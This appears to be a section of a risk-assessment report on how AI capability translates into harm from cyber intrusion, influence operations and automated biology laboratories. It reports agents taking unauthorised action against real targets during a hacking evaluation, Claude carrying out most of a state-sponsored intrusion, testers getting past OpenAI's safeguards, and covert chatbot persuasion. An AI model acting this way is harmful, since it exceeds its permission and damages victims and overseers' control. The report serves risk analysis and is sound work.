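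On the simulated networks, performance rose by a similar amount each time the token budget was multiplied by the same factor. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no particular skill from the operator. No model finished the company network with fewer than 30 million tokens.

Extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, as in programming. On a benchmark of health questions, where models get no such feedback, every model stopped improving within its usual computation budget. Planning laboratory work is more like answering health questions, so someone doing it gains less from extra computation.

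Computation is also cheap compared with expert labour. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. If a model succeeded in three out of ten runs at that price, each takeover of the simulated company would cost about $280 on average, compared with 20 hours of an expert's time. A run with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker model that anyone can download, cost $1.19. As prices fall, attackers can afford more and longer attempts, so the risk can rise between model releases.

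### Intrusions in the real world

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had stopped a spying operation that used its Claude model (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary of Anthropic's findings by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group tried to get into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently.

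According to *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), an analysis by Anthropic staff, the group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. It used about 30 kinds of technique, and dozens of less dangerous users of the same model used at least as many. Guru and colleagues think the group stood out because it had built software that let the model carry out one stage after another and choose the next step on its own.

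This is the clearest public case of AI doing the work of an intrusion from reconnaissance to theft, but it is weaker evidence of uplift because a state-sponsored group could have hired people to do the same work. The model may have saved the group staff and time without enabling it to do anything new. The figure of 80 to 90% measures Claude's share of the work, and the remainder may have included the most important decisions.

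Most attackers used AI less ambitiously. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69% had used Claude to develop tools in preparation for an attack, but only 6.5% had used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. Attackers were using models mainly for the stages that most resemble ordinary programming.

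The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, as more people with low or moderate skill used the model during live operations. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. They left out banned accounts with too little detail to classify, and their risk score measures how worrying an account's behaviour was, not whether an attack succeeded.

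AI agents have also acted against real targets when nobody wanted them to. In 2026, AISI disclosed that agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission during a routine hacking evaluation. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged it could have reacted sooner to prevent a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The small number of people who want to carry out a biological attack limits the risk of one. That limit is weaker for computer intrusion, because an agent can cause an intrusion while its operators are only trying to test it.

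### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent it, protects even networks whose software has no faults. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* judged that AI lacked a skill needed to break encryption.

By July, researchers at Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to improve known attacks on two algorithms, a newer digital signature scheme and a deliberately weakened version of a common cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes both improvements as substantial research advances that did not affect any system in use.

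On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses had always existed because they lie in the underlying mathematics, but they do not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that on 3 December the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed a new, valid discovery related to algorithms now in use.

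None of this means that someone with these models can now read encrypted messages. Both companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that they will not publish their methods. A mathematical weakness may greatly reduce the work needed to break an algorithm and still leave far more work than anyone could do. Taken strictly, the February view may still be right, but it is now much riskier to rely on it for planning, because within ten months AI had contributed to real advances in the field.

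The discovery needed no materials or premises beyond computers, so this kind of progress should closely follow general capability. Replacing the affected cryptography is slower. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish replacing it in their own systems several years from now, but have moved their target to the first half of 2027. Most organisations have fewer engineers to spare.

### Where capability stops short of harm

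The tests described so far mostly measure an attacker's chance of success, which is only one part of the risk, and they measure it on systems that nobody is defending.

On a defended network, each failed attempt risks exposing the intruder. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* asked experts how AI would change the number of attacks each group makes in a year. Some expected a large increase because models speed up the slowest technical work. Others thought that the need to avoid detection and the time people spend checking a model's work would still limit the number. The experts agreed moderately well about weaker models and disagreed most about the strongest.

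If a control system has no connection to any outside network, an attacker may have to reach it in person or through a supplier, and a better AI model does not remove that physical step. The industrial simulation did not include this kind of isolation. Both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 at first got stuck there on the ordinary office computers that lead to the controls, so their early failures are weak evidence of how hard industrial equipment is for AI to attack. Many real control systems are also less isolated than their owners would like. In November 2026, NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned that the UK would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

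A successful intruder still has to turn access into something they want. A spy has to work out which of a million stolen files matter, and a model can do much of that reading. A criminal who locks a company's data has to get the company to pay, then collect and spend the money without being caught. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gang breaks into ten companies a year and has only enough negotiators for ten. If AI lets it break into 40, its income may hardly change until it finds more negotiators or gives that work to a model too. The total harm to victims could still rise, since all 40 companies would have to repair their systems.

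Evidence from actual attacks suggests that harm lags behind capability. GPT-5.5 went on general release in the spring of 2026, although it matched the hacking skill of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to a small group. AISI's testers needed only six hours to find a way past OpenAI's safeguards in the version they examined. If risk followed capability at once, intrusions should have surged soon after the release. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that skeptics of Anthropic's warnings also pointed to GPT-5.5's launch.

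The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks starting in September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency's finding that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The tools gave attackers no capabilities that a typical attacker had previously lacked. AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, largely through software built for security testing combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. In the earlier arithmetic, the number of attempts had risen, while the targets remained about as difficult as before. The agency's account includes no figure for the damage.

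Part of the delay comes from the time open models take to catch up. AISI found in mid-2026 that the best downloadable models matched the hacking skill of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap may widen. A joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI (2026), found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model then awaiting open release, performed significantly below the newest closed models. Once developers publish a downloadable model, they can't withdraw it or monitor how people use it.

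### Defenders with the same models

The most important difference from biological attack may be that defenders can use the same skill directly. A model that finds a weakness in a program can report it to the program's owner, who can fix it for every user. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which AISI used frontier models to search its own cloud systems for settings that left them exposed. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and other signatories of an open letter argued that AI already gives defenders new ways to fix weaknesses that have built up over years, and that defenders should use the time before attackers catch up.

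*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several other advantages that defenders have. They outnumber attackers, decide how their own networks are built and can monitor them. Attackers, however, choose their targets and timing, and need to succeed only once. AI strengthens both sides, so the risk depends on who puts a new model to use first and how thoroughly.

After finding a weakness, defenders have to write a fix, check that it does not break anything and install it on every affected machine, including old equipment that nobody has touched for years. A model can help write and check the fix, but installation often has to wait for a budget, a maintenance date or a supplier. AISI has pointed to the British government's preparations for a possible wave of security updates, as models find faults faster than organisations are used to fixing them. The NCSC now wants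 IT teams to install fixes within hours. An organisation that takes months will be more exposed than before, even if its defenders have the same model as its attackers, because attackers can learn from each published fix where to look.

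## Influence operations

Anyone running an influence operation has to write messages, fit them to an audience, get them in front of people, and change what those people believe and, usually, what they do. Almost none of this work is physical, so how much a better model increases the threat depends on which of these tasks it can do.

AI models have written fluent posts in many languages for years. The writing step already succeeds nearly every time, so in the step model better AI barely raises its success rate. Newer models mainly make content cheaper to produce and add images and video. Campaigns in the 2026 American midterm elections spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, according to Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026).

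Models can also tailor a message to its reader, but this seems to matter less than many people feared. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a particular position. The researchers measured how far the conversations shifted people's agreement on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. Giving a model personal information about the participant added only 0.43 points to that shift. *Testing Theories of Political Persuasion Using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that messages aimed at particular kinds of people did little better than a single generic message.

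### How persuasion depends on the model

The models in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments are now old, but the experiments separated the effect of a model's size from the effect of the training its developer adds afterwards, two things that usually change together. They measured size by the computation used in initial training. A tenfold increase made models 1.59 points more persuasive (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). The gain was 1.83 points among open models that all received the same later training, and 0.32 points (interval −1.2 to 1.9) among commercial models, whose later training differs between companies.

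Later training made a larger difference than size. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers believed to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. Increasing size alone added 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in computation, so a developer would need about 160 times as much computation to get the same gain that way. Training for persuasion added 2.3 points to open models and made a small one about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

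Developers also use later training to improve coding and reasoning, so models may still become more persuasive as their general capability improves. But they can also become more persuasive without that improvement. A propagandist who gave a small open model the right training could get most of the persuasive effect of a leading model, and no AI company could cut off their access.

In a successor study, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two experiments with 19,145 people and seven models from 2025. In the first, a conversation with AI raised support for an immigration policy by 20 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. Earlier work with an older model had found no clear difference between AI and human campaign messages, so models seem to have become more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and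 Le attribute this to recent gains in general capability.

The comparison between models gives that explanation less support. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on a difficult exam covering many academic fields. A month later it was about as persuasive as OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 and less persuasive than Claude Sonnet 4.

A single instruction could matter more than the choice of model. In the second experiment, GPT-5 moved opinion by 20 points when the researchers told it just to persuade, but by 11 when they told it to rely on facts and evidence. The gap between models was smaller, with the most persuasive moving opinion by 19 points and the least persuasive by 12. The instruction to use facts had worked best in the 2025 experiments, and it still helped Claude and Grok, so an operator cannot assume that a method tuned on one model will work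 on another.

### AI against expert persuaders

In June 2026, researchers from AISI and Oxford reported that AI had overtaken expert humans at persuasion by text (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. Participants exchanged messages with a partner without being told whether it was a person or an AI. The 295 human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers. They could prepare in advance and compete for £1,000 bonuses.

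The first three experiments covered ten British policy questions. In the two that included debaters, AI moved opinion about 14 points more on a 100-point scale than a neutral conversation did, and 6.0 points more than the debaters did. In the third experiment, it moved opinion 5.9 points more than canvassers did. The researchers then let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at key moments, but the AI was still more persuasive by 4.1 points.

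In the fourth experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could donate some of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by about 7 pence over the control group. AI increased it by 21 pence, slightly more than three times as much (nearly three times in the paper's first version). The interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, so the true ratio could be much higher or lower.

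Much of the AI's advantage came from speed. It replied in under a second with about 290 words, while debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across people and models, the number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far it moved opinion, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Models have written faster than people for years, so their win over the experts is weaker evidence than it seems that models keep getting more persuasive as their general capability grows.

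Most of the effect also faded. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who responded, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. Anyone seeking a lasting change would have to reach the same people repeatedly, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

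### From belief to behaviour

Changing someone's opinion does not reliably change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found sizeable effects on political behaviour, but the conversations that changed attitudes most were not necessarily the ones that changed behaviour. Filling conversations with information, which was very effective at changing attitudes, was less effective at changing behaviour. A model's score on a test of attitude change is therefore a poor guide to how many people it could get to protest or vote. Donating part of an unexpected £1, which the study measured, is also a much smaller decision than protesting or voting.

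Operators often hope that the people they convince will spread the message. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI could substantially raise or lower their belief. But the AI's arguments for the theory had little effect on the mock social media posts participants wrote afterwards, while its arguments against the theory had a large effect. A later correction also reversed the increase in belief. If people behave this way on real platforms, those a propagandist persuades will persuade few others.

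### The same skill in a different setting

Participants in these experiments had agreed to a conversation, unlike most people an influence operation wants to reach. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation. On a finer scale, the open conversation's effect was about ten times as large (0.36 against 0.034 standard deviations).

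The open conversation showed that AI could change these people's minds, so a lack of skill probably doesn't explain the weak covert result. A covert chatbot has to wait for users to raise the topic. If they seldom brought up economic policy, it had few chances to argue, and a more persuasive model would have had just as few. Covert arguments may also have to be milder, because repeatedly pushing one view would reveal the chatbot's aim. Covert persuasion would work better on topics people discuss every day if the lack of chances mattered most, but it might not if the main problem was that the arguments were too mild.

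Hidden influence can work when someone is already making the choice in question. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot, without telling them that a fifth of the books were sponsored. Persuasion by the chatbot nearly tripled how often people chose sponsored books. The participants wanted a recommendation, and probably cared less about which book they got than most people care about their politics.

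Researchers at the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts for about four months on a Reddit community where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The Decoder reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 of the awards that users give to comments that change their view, or about one for every 13 comments. Nobody had agreed to take part, so the experiment was closer to a real operation than a survey is. But the choice of forum gave the researchers an advantage, because everyone who started a discussion had asked for counterarguments, which few social media users do.

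Real operations also rely heavily on posts and articles, which people read without replying. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, so results from conversations will overstate the effect of an operation that mainly publishes posts and articles.

### Reach

Attention limits influence operations much as materials limit weapons programmes. Tadepalli reports that when one campaign used AI chatbots to text voters before the 2026 midterms, only 1.7% replied. Of those who replied, 10–20% stayed engaged for an hour or more.

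Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 voters, 1.7% of them reply, and every reply leads to a conversation as effective as the open one in the experiment by Velez and colleagues. The campaign would gain about 357 supporters, or 0.36% of the people it texted. If their support then faded as much as opinions did in the AISI and Oxford study, about 50 of them would remain supporters several months later.

Low reach keeps the number of supporters a chatbot gains small, but a chatbot twice as persuasive would still gain twice as many. Low reach therefore does not by itself weaken coupling, just as harder physical steps did not in the earlier arithmetic. Coupling is weak here because better general capability seems to raise persuasiveness only modestly and may not raise the reply rate at all.

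The cost of reaching people also removes much of AI's price advantage. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) accounts for both the cost of getting people to receive a message and the chance that they accept it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, gives the paper's estimate as $48 to $75 for each voter persuaded by AI, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. A chatbot's side of a conversation costs very little, so most of that cost presumably comes from finding people and getting them to talk.

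A covert operator has fewer ways to reach people than an open campaign does. Buying advertisements can reveal who is paying, and a new account has no followers. Platforms can demand proof of identity or remove accounts that act together, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues expect such checks to tighten as AI improves. They also consider whether people will learn to dismiss AI arguments, but so far labelling a message as AI-generated has not made it less persuasive.

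Competition also limits reach. If every campaign doubles its output and people read no more than before, each campaign still gets the same share of their attention. An operator who adopts AI before its rivals may gain a larger share for a while, but the advantage will shrink as the others catch up. Better models could therefore greatly increase the amount of propaganda without much changing whose messages people read.

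AI can help an operator reach an audience that someone else has built. A model can write a convincing pitch to an editor, invent a career for a fake journalist and produce the article. If the editor accepts, the operator reaches the publication's readers without having earned their trust. This is the most plausible way for general AI capability to increase an operation's reach, and some recent operations have tried it.

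### What real operations achieved

OpenAI has published reports since 2024 on influence operations that used its models. It grades each operation from one to six on the Breakout Scale, based on how far the operation's messages spread beyond its own accounts. None of the five operations in the first report scored above two. Tadepalli notes that many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

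More elaborate operations have not always done better. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described a supposed research institute in Israel whose website carried copied academic work and an index that rated countries' sovereignty in Russia's favour. The campaign appeared to have reached relatively small audiences.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covers two operations the company disclosed in October, one by a Russian group that ran a fake research centre in Latin America and one by an Iranian group that invented journalists. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the Iranian group placed almost 100 articles under false names. OpenAI put the Russian operation in category five, higher than any operation it had disrupted before.

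The Russian operation seems to have owed its reach largely to people on the ground and an institution that looked genuine, which any well-funded group could have arranged before language models existed. The rise from two to five may therefore not be the result of two years of better models. The group mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see it using the models to create campaign content, though AI did help to make fake leaked documents. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that much of the centre's published work was original research by local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

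The scale also measures how far messages spread, not whether they changed anyone's mind. Some of the evidence of success comes from the operators themselves, who have a reason to exaggerate when they report to superiors. Effects are even harder to isolate when an operation joins an existing argument. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June 2026, describes accounts, probably run from China, that claimed data centres were raising families' electricity bills. Many Americans were already debating the subject, so a shift in opinion would be weak evidence that the posts had worked.

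Tadepalli takes the midterms as further evidence that AI persuasion fails outside experiments. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending on AI-generated advertisements, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This counts against a very large effect, but so many other things move votes and polls that a one-point effect could have gone unnoticed. Most of that money also went to advertisements, which test cheap production rather than conversation, where AI persuades best.

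Public disclosures probably miss some successful operations, possibly including the most successful ones. OpenAI can report only what it detects on its own services, so it can't detect operators who use a downloadable model instead.

### Volume, skill and effect

The volume of propaganda closely followed AI capability until models could write well enough. It now depends more on price and on how many accounts an operator can keep open, though better agents could still increase it by letting one person manage more accounts.

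Models become more persuasive as they become more capable, but slowly. In the 2025 experiments, the average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points, and a tenfold larger model added 1.59 points, an increase of about 17%. The persuasion results don't suggest growth as fast as that of hacking skill, although the measures are too different for an exact comparison.

The actual effect of an influence operation seems to be the part that depends least on AI capability, because an outside group has to win attention and trust, which a model does not provide. Influence operations therefore depend less on general capability than intrusion does, although they require about as little physical work.

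Companies that run popular chatbots are an exception because they already have an audience. About half of American adults use chatbots, and about 42% of those users search for information with them, according to survey figures in McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Covert argument moved opinion by only about one point in eight weeks, but a shift of that size among so many people could decide a close election. Chen, Kalla and Le warn that malicious actors could take control of these systems to exploit people's reliance on AI for political advice. If they did so by hacking, better intrusion skills would give them an audience they could not get through better propaganda, and the risks from intrusion and influence operations would rise together.

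## Laboratory automation and robots

The argument for weak coupling in biology assumes that a person has to do the laboratory work. In RAND's hacking experiment, AI agents succeeded where most beginners advised by chatbots had failed. Something similar could happen in biology if AI controlled machines that did the laboratory work. A person would then order the work through a computer instead of doing it by hand.

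Laboratories have used robots for decades, mostly to repeat one task many times. Ginkgo Bioworks' *What is an autonomous lab?* says many of these machines stand idle because engineers designed them to run one or two procedures very quickly, which makes them little use for anything else. According to Michigan Public's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026), Ginkgo's founders set out nearly two decades ago to replace manual laboratory work with robots. The company now wants scientists to state what they want to measure and leave the individual movements to software.

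People use the phrase "automated laboratory" for several things. A remote laboratory runs experiments that customers order online, so a customer needs no equipment or premises but still has to know what to order. In an AI-directed laboratory, software agents plan the experiments, instruct the machines and interpret the results, which reduces the expertise a user needs. A general-purpose robot would work at an ordinary bench and handle tasks it had not been individually programmed to do, so its owner would not need a purpose-built laboratory. A project can combine more than one of these, as when OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a remote laboratory run by Ginkgo.

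### Planning experiments and instructing machines

AI has advanced further in planning than in any other laboratory work. In December 2025, OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, asked GPT-5 to improve a common procedure for copying DNA. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes how the model proposed changes over several rounds, using the results of each round to plan the next. The best combination of changes yielded 79 times as many correct copies from the same amount of DNA. Scientists carried out the experiments and uploaded the data, but did not guide the model's choices.

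The task suited an AI model because success was measured by a number to raise and each round took only a day or two, which is quick for biology. Competent people also carried out the experiments. When a beginner's experiment fails, the cause may be the plan or the beginner's technique, so the result is much less useful to the model. Many of the changes that did best at first had smaller effects when the scientists repeated them, and OpenAI notes that the improvements are specific to this set-up.

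General models have also begun to do design work that used to require specialist biology software. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported new protein designs for five targets, with evidence of binding for each target. According to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), 35 of 322 designs (10.9%) bound in laboratory tests. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialist design tool, had reported 19%, though the experiments differed. Specialist models still supplied the sequences for OpenAI's proteins and chose which candidates to test, and OpenAI worked with a protein company, Onava, on the laboratory tests.

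In a second round, the GPT-6 models redesigned the parts of small antibodies that attach to a target, and 128 of 182 new sequences bound. Anthropic's Claude has had similar success, with designs that worked for 14 of 15 targets, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026).

Specialist biology tools could in principle improve slowly while general models improved quickly. But once a general model can do biological design itself, progress in reasoning and coding improves the design step too. 凤凰网科技 reports that on one computer-scored test of protein design, 43.7% of the designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the requirements, compared with 27.8% of those from RFdiffusion, a specialist tool.

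A design tool that succeeds about one time in nine is most useful to someone who can test many designs. If each design independently had a 10.9% chance of binding, testing 20 would give a 90% chance of at least one success, compared with 10.9% for testing only one. Cheap automated testing would therefore make an AI model more useful even if the model did not improve.

A plan also has to become instructions that a particular machine can follow. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that autonomous laboratory work requires more than a plausible plan. Scientists at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), an American government laboratory with several autonomous robots, have found setting up each experiment surprisingly slow. PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak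 to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026) introduces AutoLabs, a system of AI agents that translates a scientist's goal into commands for the robot.

This translation is a form of programming, so it should improve about as fast as other programming. It was also one of the main reasons a laboratory with robots still needed specialists to run them.

### Handling

On 4 November 2026, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described in *Nature* a laboratory called AutoDNA, in which AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into molecular biology experiments. *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, contrasts it with earlier AI laboratories, where experts usually chose the instruments, fixed the procedure and set the rules for improving it, while AI helped with separate parts. AutoDNA's agents handle the work from searching the literature to revising the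 plan based on the results. Each instrument has a plain-language description of what it can do and a standard command for using it, so a model can call it much as a program calls other software.

AutoDNA links more than 20 types of instrument, and robotic arms carry samples between them. EconoTimes' *Shanghai Jiao Tong’s AutoDNA Coordinates Work Across More Than 20 Types* (2026) describes four demonstrations. AutoDNA made DNA with yields comparable to experts', ran several procedures at once 3.2 times as fast, and found a cancer mutation that clinical testing had also found. In the longest demonstration, it used 11,382 hardware operations to store digital information in DNA and recover it exactly.

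That is a demanding test of reliability. If a single failed operation would have ruined the run, the machines would have needed a failure rate below about one in 16,000 to have a 50% chance of finishing. They could probably have tolerated more failures than that, because data storage systems usually include spare information for correcting errors. Still, few people could do thousands of small operations by hand in a row without a serious mistake.

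EconoTimes describes the human work as maintenance, such as restocking. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, reports that people built and configured the laboratory, prepared the supplies, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The two accounts are mostly consistent if EconoTimes is describing only what people did while the experiments were running. Turner's list is more relevant to misuse, because an attacker without a working laboratory would need all of that help.

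All of AutoDNA's demonstrations involved DNA or similar molecules, not living cells or animals. This is a large omission, because the Soviet programme and Aum Shinrikyo had so much trouble with living material. But cells would not necessarily be the hardest part for a machine. In the Active Site trial, beginners kept human cells alive far more often than they assembled DNA, and how hard a task is for people doesn't reliably predict how hard it is to automate.

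A robot in OpenAI's 2025 project handled living cells. The company Robot on Rails built it with Red Queen Bio, combining a language model that turned plain English into actions, a camera system that located the equipment, and software that planned the arm's movements. The robot ran both the standard DNA-copying method and one of GPT-5's early improvements. The improved method did 2.13 times as well as the standard one when the robot ran them and 2.39 times as well when people did, so tests on the robot correctly identified the better method. But the robot produced only about a tenth as many successful copies as people did. Its weaker handling outweighed the gain from the improved method, so the robot using that method produced about a fifth as many copies as a person using the standard one.

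OpenAI's project with Ginkgo tested how many experiments such a system could run. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Che, Thavarajah and colleagues had GPT-5 direct Ginkgo's remote laboratory in a search for cheaper ways to make a protein without living cells. The cost per gram fell 40% below the best previous result, and the protein made per litre rose by 27%. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that the search took two months and more than 36,000 tests. One of the project's leaders did not know at the start whether they could design a single working experiment.

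The 36,000 tests over two months averaged about 600 a day. A laboratory like Ginkgo's therefore gives people doing physical work some of the easy retries that help digital attackers. But this was a special case because every test was a variation on the same reaction, and laboratory robots have always done such repetitive work well. Staff at two well-funded companies had also set up the system.

### Noticing failures and keeping the laboratory running

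A machine can carry out every command correctly and still produce a useless result. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) describes a "reality gap" between a biological experiment on paper and in practice. Its examples include contamination, mixed-up samples, drifting conditions, and silent failures, in which a step goes wrong without any alert. A person at the bench might notice that a tube looks emptier than it should, but a robot can detect this only if it has the right sensor and software to check for it.

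An automated laboratory can also misread its results and spend days building on the mistake. The A-Lab, run by the University of California, Berkeley and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, combines robots with an AI agent that reads the results and proposes the next experiments. In 2023, a paper in *Nature* reported that the lab had made dozens of new materials within days without human help. The journal later published a correction after outside researchers raised questions about the materials (Scientific American, *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*).

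Machines can now diagnose some laboratory failures. *华大智造联合上海人工智能实验室发布“Physical AI”成果* (范, 2026) describes ProtoPilot, a system from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a subsidiary of the sequencing company MGI. When one of its experiments went wrong, ProtoPilot identified a likely reason and produced a revised plan. This is a single example from an article that reads like a company announcement. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind* also reports that the company's model for life scientists has become better at troubleshooting laboratory work.

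In an automated laboratory, a model can read the instruments' records directly, so Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection that the model depends on a beginner to describe the problem no longer applies. The records still leave out anything the instruments do not measure.

People still do nearly all the restocking, cleaning and repair. These jobs need little scientific training, but they are hard to automate because they are varied and happen in awkward places. A company can hire someone to do them, but a person working in secret would have to do them alone or trust somebody else.

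### How fast physical skills improve

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) estimated time horizons from published benchmark scores for software, mathematics, science questions and computer use. It measured Tesla's self-driving software separately, using the typical time between failures. Horizons for software and reasoning were doubling every two to six months, compared with about every 20 months for self-driving.

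| Domain, as measured in 2025 | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | About 3 months | 16-fold |
| METR's software and research tasks | About 4 months | 8-fold |
| Self-driving | About 20 months | 1.5-fold |

On the logarithmic scale, self-driving improved about a fifth as fast as software, and hacking improved 0.9 times as fast. If laboratory robots followed the pattern of cars, general progress in AI would improve their handling, but only weakly.

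That comparison is weak evidence because it covers only one company's cars up to 2025 and sets performance on real roads against performance on benchmarks. METR warns that benchmarks tend to be easier than real work and may favour areas where progress is quick. Some of the gap between driving and software could therefore come from how researchers measured them.

In some ways, laboratory work should be easier to automate than driving. Engineers can fix every instrument in position, keep people out and design containers that suit the robot's grip. A mistake usually ruins only a sample, so the robot can try again. But driving is a single job on which car companies have collected enormous amounts of data, while laboratory work consists of many small jobs with much less data for each.

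METR found that when models had to operate a computer by looking at the screen or working through web pages, their time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning tasks. These time horizons were growing at a similar rate, but were about two years behind. On one of the computer-use benchmarks, inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures its creators examined. If robots follow this pattern, their physical skills will improve about as fast as general capability while staying a roughly constant time behind it. If they progress like self-driving cars instead, the gap will keep widening.

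METR's regularly updated *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, whose last listed update was in May 2026, does not settle which is right because it mainly covers software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The newer evidence on robots comes from individual laboratories. In late 2025, the Robot on Rails machine produced a tenth of what people did, and in late 2026 AutoDNA matched yields that experts had optimised. The two systems used different equipment for different work, so these results do not show a tenfold improvement in a year, but they do show that machine handling does not always give poor results.

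AutoDNA's instruments did the delicate work and its arms carried samples between them, so it also did not need a robot with near-human dexterity. A purpose-built laboratory can therefore avoid the problems that make general-purpose robots hard to build. OpenAI calls the machine in Robot on Rails a flexible, generalised laboratory robot, but its makers had tuned it for versions of one procedure.

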